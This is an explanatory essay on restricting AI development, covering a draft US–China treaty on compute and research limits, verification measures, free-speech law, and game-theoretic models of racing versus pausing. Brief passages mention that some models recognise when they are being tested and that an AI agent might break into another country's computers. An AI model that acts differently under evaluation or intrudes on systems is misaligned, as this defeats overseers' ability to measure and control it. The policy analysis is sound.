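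Nobody has a complete list of attempts to restrict technology, and successful restraint leaves few traces. If a committee quietly refuses to fund a dangerous project in its first year, no accident or product results, and usually nobody writes a history of it. Suppose people tried 200 restrictions and half of them worked. If historians heard of 80% of the failures but only 20% of the successes, they would count 80 failures and 20 successes and conclude that restrictions work one time in five.

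Some researchers have looked specifically for cases where restraint succeeded. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that its researchers had investigated and about a dozen that they had not. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected about 160 candidates but says that many need much more analysis. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes a surprising number of technologies that people delayed or abandoned even though many at the time thought them inevitable. These lists are good evidence that technological progress is not always unstoppable, but they can't show how often restraint succeeds, because their compilers were looking for technologies that people did not pursue.

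Some apparent cases of restraint may not be restraint. Airships, which AI Impacts lists as a possible case but has not examined, may have disappeared mainly because aeroplanes were better. Human cloning is also a doubtful case, because it hardly works and few people want it, which makes a ban easy to keep.

Secret violations leave few traces. In 1985, a historian could have described the Biological Weapons Convention as ten years of successful restraint, even though the secret Soviet biological weapons programme was then at its height. The clearest successes, such as the nuclear test bans, covered activities that were the hardest to hide. Restrictions on work that is easy to conceal may therefore have been less successful than they appear, and most AI research is easy to conceal.

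## Could a ban on AI research be enforced?

Governments could probably enforce a ban on large AI experiments, which need thousands of chips in buildings that are hard to hide. They would find it much harder to stop people from thinking of new methods and testing them on a few computers. American law also protects the publication of research more strongly than the release of a model.

### What the draft treaty would forbid

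In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty that they hope the United States and China will lead. It combines limits on training, a register of chips and restrictions on research. Its unit for chips is the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
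| Training a new model | Below 10^22 FLOP | Unrestricted |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Keeping AI chips together or networked | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only at a declared, monitored site |

The separate limit on older models exists because developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are open-weight, so nobody can withdraw them, but the limit would stop developers from improving them much.

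A developer would have to report its code, data and expected compute before a run that needs approval. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Officials could make exceptions for work such as safety testing, medical technology and self-driving cars.

Each country would have 120 days to move its larger groups of chips to declared sites and submit a register of their location, type and number. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

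The rule would affect few private individuals, because sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen of these chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a forbidden run on unregistered chips would be impractically slow. However, the limit is already low enough to be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think investigators could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but might struggle to find groups of fewer than 100.

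The treaty would restrict four kinds of research:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would make it significantly more capable or greatly reduce the compute it needs
- ways to train powerful models outside monitored sites or to evade the limits on compute
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office would decide which of this work to prohibit and which only to monitor. Countries would have to stop anyone from doing the prohibited work, and could not fund, teach or publish it. Research on a particular application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance AI's general abilities.

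### Why a limit on compute weakens over time

Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They include it in their proposal because, as algorithms improve, developers can build more capable models within a fixed compute limit.

Suppose better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given capability by *r* each year. To hold capability constant, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall after *t* years to

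10^24 / *r*^*t*.

Scher and colleagues use *r* = 3. Since 3^4.2 is about 100, the cap would have to fall by a factor of 100, to 10^22 FLOP, after a little over four years. Sixteen H100s can do that much computing in a week. Governments would have to lower the registration limit from 16 chips to about a sixth of one, roughly the computing power of a high-end gaming graphics card, to make a forbidden run on unregistered chips take two years again. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

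The true value of *r* is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated it by placing 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They modelled a model's capability *C* as

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *F* is training compute, *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*). Their central values, 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, give a factor of about 6.

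Their full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. It is so wide mainly because they could estimate *k* from only three families of models, all made by Meta. Two imply a yearly factor of 4 or 5, and the third implies 20. When Ho and colleagues looked only at the models with the best algorithms of their time, the central estimate rose to 9.

| Yearly factor | Where it comes from | Time until a cap of 10^24 must fall to 10^22 |
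|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 6.6 years |
| 3 | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 years |
| 6 | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 2.6 years |
| 9 | Ho and colleagues, best algorithms only | 2.1 years |
| 50 | Top of the range in Ho and colleagues | 1.2 years |

Algorithmic efficiency may not grow at the same rate for all training runs, because some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), algorithms may have become only 20 times more efficient over ten years for runs of about 10^16 FLOP, or about 1.35 times per year. An earlier estimate for the field was 22,000 times over ten years, or about 2.7 times per year. If the pattern holds, home computers would become dangerous more slowly than the simple calculation suggests. But a run of 10^16 FLOP is a million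 times smaller than the largest one the treaty would leave unmonitored, so this is weak evidence about runs large enough to be a concern.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Officials can prepare for a steady trend by lowering the cap on a schedule, but they would have little warning of a jump. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that the cap would hardly affect it.

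Cheaper chips are a related problem because they let more people afford a training run of 10^24 FLOP, though they don't make the run more capable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, this would cut the price of a given capability by a factor of about 100 in three and a half years. This is the reason for restricting research on chips as well as on algorithms.

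### What makes AI research detectable

Most machine learning ideas need to be tested on chips. In his June 2026 paper on verification, Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half the treaty's registration limit, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

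Anyone who wants to use an idea in a frontier model has to test it at large scale, and large tests are easier to notice than small ones. A research ban would therefore do more to stop people from proving and using new methods than from inventing them.

A ban would also be easier to enforce because few people can do frontier research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable figure for everyone whose work might matter. Authorities could plausibly keep track of the researchers at the leading companies, but not of the millions or tens of millions of people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

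A ban could slow research considerably even if some people broke it. Scher informally guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most researchers and investors would obey the law. The ban's success would also depend on how productive the remaining researchers were. If 10% of the work continued and produced 10% of the usual progress (measured on a logarithmic scale), the cap would not have to fall to 10^22 FLOP for about 42 years. If they were unusually productive and achieved half the usual progress, it would have to fall that far in a little over eight years.

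AI that can do research makes a ban harder to enforce because it could replace the scientists who had obeyed the ban, and software is easier to copy and hide than a team of people. But it also makes enforcement easier in one way, because inspectors can monitor an AI system constantly without invading anyone's privacy. A ban that relies on the scarcity of human experts will probably become less effective as AI improves.

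### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher lists 28 measures that could help countries check that others are obeying a research ban. A few of them, such as teaching researchers the rules, support verification without being a form of it. He groups them by target:

| Target | Number of measures | Example | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers | The US financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010 |
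| Organisations known to have the relevant skills | 12 | Placing full-time auditors inside them | Government inspectors have worked at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 |
| Declared chips | 5 | Monitoring chips for signs of banned experiments | Cloud companies look for unauthorised cryptocurrency mining |
| The spread of knowledge and AI models | 3 | Keeping existing algorithms and data secret | American law makes nuclear weapon designs secret by default |

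Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be most useful against secret projects. A secret programme needs skilled staff, and some of them may share the fears that led to the ban. Countries could start protecting whistleblowers, interviewing researchers and collecting signed declarations fairly quickly. Much of the chip monitoring would take years to develop, and countries might need the ban before then.

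For known organisations, Scher favours automated checks. An AI system could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, so foreign inspectors would not see the company's trade secrets. The inspectors would still have to check that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tampered with the AI.

Inspectors could also review the code for each large training run and look for methods that nobody knew about when the ban began. This check can work even when the authorities failed to detect the original research. A new method is much less useful to a developer who can't use it on the largest groups of chips.

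The most serious gap is that inspectors can't monitor chips they don't know about. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially if AI becomes good at research before a treaty takes effect, because a secret project would then need chips but hardly any experts. Testing finished models can't make up for this. An unexplained improvement would justify an investigation, but nobody can yet establish the limit of what a model can do, and some models recognise when they are being tested.

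Officials reviewing research plans in advance would also make mistakes, because it is hard to predict what a project will lead to. They would block some harmless work and approve some work that turned out to be dangerous.

The draft treaty's rules on surprise inspections are weak because each inspection would need the consent of every member of the treaty's executive council. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't allow a country to refuse a surprise inspection, though no member has ever requested one. Verification can show whether a country is complying, but it doesn't establish whether rivals would want to comply.

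### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, in which the government forbids publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that a law making AI research secret would be a classic prior restraint. Courts presume such laws are unconstitutional unless the government can show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety.

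This test is a poor fit for the argument for restricting research, which is mostly about many small improvements adding up. If 100 papers together produced a threefold gain in a year, each would on average reduce the compute needed by about 1%. A government could hardly claim that one such paper posed an immediate and irreparable threat. It would have a stronger case against a breakthrough like the transformer, but officials might not recognise one in time. The transformer, for example, first appeared in a 2017 paper about machine translation.

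Computer code has some protection too. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to export an encryption program he had written as an academic project. A federal court agreed that the rules restricted his speech. On appeal, judges distinguished source code, which people write and read, from the machine instructions a computer runs. That ruling isn't binding, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question. Other appeal courts have since held that code can be both expressive and functional, and that judges should consider what it does when deciding how far the government may regulate it.

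Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers discuss them among themselves, but not a model's weights, which are billions of numbers that instruct a machine. Research inside a company might get less protection than research at a university. They expect courts to accept a licensing system for releasing models if developers can challenge decisions through fair procedures, though Congress would first have to create the system by law.

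The American government could therefore stop a company from publishing a dangerous model more easily than it could stop a professor from explaining how to train one. A law against running certain large experiments would probably also be easier to defend than a law against describing them, because it would limit speech only indirectly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supervised *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), cautions on its page for the project that the analysis is outside the institute's expertise and is a starting point for further work.

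### The nuclear precedent

The closest American precedent for secret research is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It created a category called "restricted data", which covers information about making nuclear weapons and producing their fuel. Such information is secret as soon as anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document, and it stays secret unless officials release it.

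Nobody knows whether this rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked the article for several months, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled. Prosecutors rarely charge people with leaking restricted data, partly because a public trial could reveal more secrets.

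The case for blocking an AI paper would be weaker in some respects than the case for blocking a bomb design, because a better training method also improves translation software and medical tools. The scarcity of uranium and plutonium reinforced nuclear secrecy, whereas AI chips are already on sale.

Secrecy can still matter when it covers an important result at the right time. In 1940, before the government required secrecy, physicists led by Leo Szilard held back a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. But Szilard and his colleagues knew which result was important and wanted to keep it secret, whereas a research ban would have to restrain AI researchers who disagreed with it.

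### Academic freedom in other countries

Many other countries protect research explicitly, but they usually allow the state to limit it for a good enough reason. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research shall be "free of constraint", but it permits limits on this freedom that are set out in law, proportionate, and necessary for a legitimate aim such as protecting other people. Germany's constitution protects research and teaching in similarly strong terms, yet some research on human embryos has been a crime there since 1991.

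A European court would therefore probably ask whether a milder measure could achieve the same result. A government could defend a narrow ban on dangerous experiments more easily than a ban on teaching a whole branch of computer science or publishing research in it. The broader ban would be especially hard to defend if the government had not first tried to limit the training of AI models.

China's constitution also promises freedom of scientific research, but Chinese courts don't strike down laws for violating it. A treaty restricting AI research could therefore face years of lawsuits in the United States and Europe but none in China. American negotiators might have to promise less than they wanted, or leave limits on publication out of the treaty.

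### Surveillance and state power

Enforcing a research ban would mean watching people who had done nothing wrong. Scher lists measures such as software that monitors employees' computers, sting operations, lie detectors, and secure workplaces where researchers can't bring their own phones. He warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

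Even honest officials would accuse many innocent people, because few researchers would be breaking the law. Suppose authorities screen 20,000 researchers, 200 of whom are violating the ban, with a method that catches 95% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. This method would flag 190 violators and 990 innocent people. If the authorities screened ten million people to find the same 200 violators, they would wrongly flag about 500,000. Lie detectors may well be less accurate than this method, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

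Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative could concentrate power far more. They think that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also note that the American government already carries out extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts nuclear publications. They would limit the danger of abuse by defining the new powers narrowly, making their use transparent and sharing control among several countries.

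The comparison with a company's owners is a strong reply for someone who thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a ban, but much weaker for someone who doubts this, because the surveillance would begin at once, whether or not the danger was real. The fact that surveillance already exists also doesn't show that more of it would be harmless.

A narrow ban would be easier to enforce, because the authorities would have to watch thousands of people rather than millions. But Scher and colleagues accept that the restriction may have to be somewhat broad within AI. They also accept that their treaty's definition of AI may be too wide and needs refining so that it clearly excludes things like spellcheckers. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could widen the list of restricted research immediately, for up to 30 days, before the executive council approved the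 change. A scientist's lawful project could therefore become restricted without warning, which would be alarming if the penalties resembled the 20-year prison terms in the Sanders–Casar bill. National laws could reduce this danger by giving researchers time to stop before any penalty applied.

A government that wanted to avoid most of this surveillance could register large groups of chips, review the code for large training runs and protect whistleblowers, while leaving people free to study and publish what they liked. This approach would be easier to defend in court and would burden few people outside the largest AI organisations. But algorithms would keep improving, so governments would have to keep lowering the registration threshold, which could cover home computers within about four years.

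## Would rival states keep to a ban?

The United States and China would have reason to keep to a joint ban if each feared losing control of a superintelligence more than it wanted to build one first, and if each could catch the other cheating in time to respond. So far they have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about incidents, but neither has offered to stop developing it.

### When stopping serves a country's own interest

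The main objection to a national ban is that a country that stops alone will fall behind those that continue. In 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited the plan when it argued that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

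The strength of this objection depends on whether the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does best by racing, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, each does best by racing if the other races and stopping if the other stops. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, so a hunter whose partner wanders off would have done better to chase a hare. Countries in a stag hunt don't want to break an agreement they expect the other side to keep, so the difficulty is getting each to trust the other.

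*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that can produce either game. A country gets 1 if it wins the race safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both countries get −*C*. The chance of losing control is 15% for a winner that raced and zero for one that paused to work on safety. But a country that pauses while its rival races will probably lose the race.

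Suppose the two countries are equally capable, the loser gets nothing (*W* = 1), and there is little uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires (0.1 on the model's scale). A country that races against a pausing rival then wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−0.15/0.1)) ≈ 0.818,

so racing is worth 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), or about 0.695 − 0.123*C*. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5. A country whose rival pauses should therefore pause too if *C* is above about 1.6, meaning that losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. The same method gives these payoffs:

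| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pausing is always best |

When *C* is between 1.6 and about 8.9, the countries are in a stag hunt, where each should pause only if the other does. Above that range, a country should pause even if its rival races. The lower threshold falls to 0.8 if the loser still gets 30% of the prize, and rises to 2.9 if racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15%. If one country is ahead and would win an equal race 73% of the time, it would join a pause once *C* passed 0.4, but the other would not join until *C* passed 2.8.

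The model's assumptions suit a pause better than a ban. In the model, a country that pauses still builds superintelligence, but slowly enough to make it perfectly safe, so a joint pause is worth as much as 0.5. If a permanent ban were worth only 0.2 to each country and nothing else changed, *C* would have to exceed 4 for the ban to be stable.

The case for stopping alone is even weaker. In the model, a country that pauses against a racing rival keeps an 18% chance of winning. A country that stopped completely would have no chance, and its rival would still run the same 15% risk of catastrophe. Stopping alone would then never be worthwhile, however large *C* was, unless it also made the rival more careful.

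Governments' decisions depend on how bad they think losing control would be, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived harm is growing. They cite the 2023 open letter and a statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of leading AI companies. In polls they cite from the same year, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and 61% of Americans thought AI put humanity at risk. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that November, and the safety institutes that several governments then founded.

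This is good evidence that AI risk became a mainstream political subject, but it doesn't show that any government's *C* is above 1.6. A government gives up very little by signing a declaration or opening a testing institute, compared with giving up superintelligence. A single poll can't show a trend, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Nearly all the evidence is Western. China signed at Bletchley, but the paper has no other evidence of what its leaders believe, which matters just as much. Two of the paper's seven writers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The paper acknowledges that competition still dominates and claims only that a self-interested moratorium may be closer than people assume.

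### Why an agreement might expire early

Even countries in a stag hunt need time to respond if the other side cheats. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long they would have. In his main example, the follower is six months behind the leader. If the leader halted, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas and has less left to copy as the gap closes.

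In a joint pause, both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A secret project therefore moves faster the later in the pause it starts. The leading country still appears to be six months ahead, but it has less time to detect the cheating and restart its own programme.

Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 1.0 for an open race and 3.2 for cheating successfully. A country whose cheating is caught in time ends up in the race and gets 1.0. If *q* is the chance of being caught in time, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*q*, so a 32% chance makes cheating no better than cooperating.

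If inspectors would find a secret project at an average rate of *m* times a month, their chance of finding it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For that chance to reach 32%, *m* × *w* must be about 0.383. Inspection lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, and cooperation raises it by only 1.5 compared with racing, so neither country will accept *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The response time, *w*, must therefore be at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months.

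| Months into the pause | Time a secret project needs to catch up | Inspection rate needed (*m*) | Value of cooperating after paying for inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The response time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, the burden of enough inspection to deter cheating outweighs the agreement's benefits, and both countries would rather race.

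The date depends heavily on the inputs, which Gan chose for illustration. If inspection cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, the agreement could last until month 10.9. Requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research would extend it to month 25.5, because cooperating would become safer and so more valuable. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which would rule out an agreement at the baseline cost of inspection.

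Deterring a rational government is also easier than stopping a determined one. With a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much inspection, more than either country would pay for in this example.

But being overtaken during a pause might not be decisive. In the same model, a leader that kept to a full 36-month pause while the follower cheated from the start would fall behind, but would still be the first to build AI better than human scientists in every field. Gan's deadline applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a government could use it for a military attack.

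The date is less reliable than the general lesson that a treaty limiting training while chips pile up becomes harder to keep each month, even if nobody cheats. Limiting the supply of chips, or keeping new ones where a secret project can't use them, would slow this.

### Plan A

Gan presents his model partly as a test for Plan A, a detailed proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. The plan comes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for the AI progress scenario *AI 2027*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Plan A's six writers include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. They offer it as a recommendation, not a forecast. *AI 2040*, the project's announcement of the plan, says superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the agreement and in 2040 with it.

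The two governments would reach a deal in 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, explains how it would work:

1. The governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the power consumption of data centres. The planners expect to find 98.5% of them.
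3. They move the chips to data centres that both sides can inspect.
4. They set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it at the same rate in both countries.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts and use that AI, under heavy guard, to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

The planners think China might agree because it has similar fears about AI and is currently behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. They assume China would cheat as much as it could, but calculate that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. On its blog, the AI Futures Project gives such a project a less than 10% chance of success.

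A reader of the blog replied that China would gain from slowing America down even if the secret project failed. This is a fair criticism of the idea that a small chance of success would deter cheating. But China's declared projects would have to slow down too, so the agreement would still limit China's gain.

Plan A's five-year pause is far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example. Inspecting new chips would help, because a secret project could use the growth in computing power only by diverting chips from monitored sites. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the planners also want each side to be able to destroy the computing power the other has added since the deal began, in case the deal breaks down. One option is remote kill switches. Another is for each country to build its new data centres where the other could safely attack them,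 such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. It is hard to imagine the US Congress or China's leaders accepting either arrangement.

The plan would do almost the opposite of banning research, by requiring frontier data centres to publish their training methods so that outsiders could check them and safety researchers could learn from them. In the online discussion of the plan, one critic argued that open publication would probably lead to an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware. One of the planners answered that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, though he was open to stricter rules if governments would support them. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which ideas spread lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. So publishing everything might make cheating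 easier to recognise but leave less time to respond.

Friedman makes the best political objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Under the proposed deal, China would get access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspection can't solve this, because the two sides would disagree about the terms even if neither could cheat.

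The planners themselves doubt that an agreement would last for generations. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted only a few years. They therefore want to finish the safety work within a decade or two. This is a problem for a permanent ban, which every later government in both countries would have to keep supporting.

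### How far apart the two countries are

American AI is slightly ahead of Chinese AI. Two leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in the British hacking tests, and the AI Futures Project assumes an American lead of four to eight months.

The size of the American lead over China makes diplomacy awkward. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. American leaders also don't want to give up their advantage.

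The United States began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 to try to protect its lead. Smugglers can evade these export controls by sending chips through third countries, and the controls also change with American policy. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

Chips are only one source of Chinese progress. The White House has accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as tighter chip controls might, gives the leader an extra month and a half. Halving the flow of ideas to the follower gives the leader almost three extra months, so better security inside American laboratories could extend America's lead more than stricter export rules.

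### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start talks between their governments. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* quotes Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, as saying the two countries should "work together to promote the development and governance of AI". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said one aim was to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors". Both governments could pursue that aim while continuing to compete with each other on AI.

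The United States and China went a little further when Xi visited Washington in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The statements are nearly identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where China's State Council uses "AI". China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said the next meeting would take place by November.

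Neither statement commits anyone to slowing down. Chinese officials have said that countries should develop AI and govern it together, which falls short of supporting a halt. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere, though a treaty like Plan A would be mostly about chips.

The incident channel could still be useful. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on. If this worked, each government would learn something about how the other's AI fails and whether the other tells the truth about it. In a stag hunt, that kind of experience can build the trust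 a larger agreement needs. But McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

### Who would have to stop

Gan's model also estimates the chance of a global catastrophe depending on which countries pause. Its starting risks are judgements taken from a scenario, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages. The estimates depend greatly on whether the first country to finish developing its AI can then protect the world from the other country's AI.

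| Who pauses | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if the other country's AI remains dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 99% |
| The leader alone, for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both, for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The best argument for a pause by the leader alone is that it can start at once, without anyone else's consent. If the danger ends once the first country finishes its AI, a one-year pause by the leader reduces the risk almost as much as a one-year joint pause, which leaves the risk at 27%. But a 12-month pause uses up the leader's whole lead, so a follower that took less care over safety would catch up. If the other country's AI remains dangerous even after the first country finishes, the leader gives up its lead for very little reduction in risk.

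A partial slowdown can do even worse. Gan tests a rule that makes developers use an older model for their research, much like the waiting period Amodei proposes. The rule lowers the risk posed by the leader's own AI from 75% to 68%. But if the follower keeps racing, the rule raises the global risk from 80% to 87%, because the follower draws closer just when AI is most dangerous. A waiting period is therefore easier to defend if China adopts one too.

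Allied countries could pause together without China. They design and manufacture most of the best AI chips, so they could restrict China's supply while their own laboratories paused. Companies also couldn't escape the rules by moving from one member country to another. Such a pause might last somewhat longer than one by the United States alone. But China has its own chip designers and factories, and an alliance that tried to hold it back would confirm the fear of containment that Friedman describes. China would then have more reason to race, and the allies would have less to offer it later in return for joining.

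A joint pause is the only one of the three that can last for years without giving the lead to a country that keeps going. The main argument against it is that it may never begin. Each country would have to accept foreign inspectors and give up its hope of winning. In both Roussel's stag hunt and Gan's model, neither side has reason to stop racing if it expects the other to race. A joint limit on large training runs has better prospects than a joint ban on research, because each country could see much more of the other's training runs than of its research.
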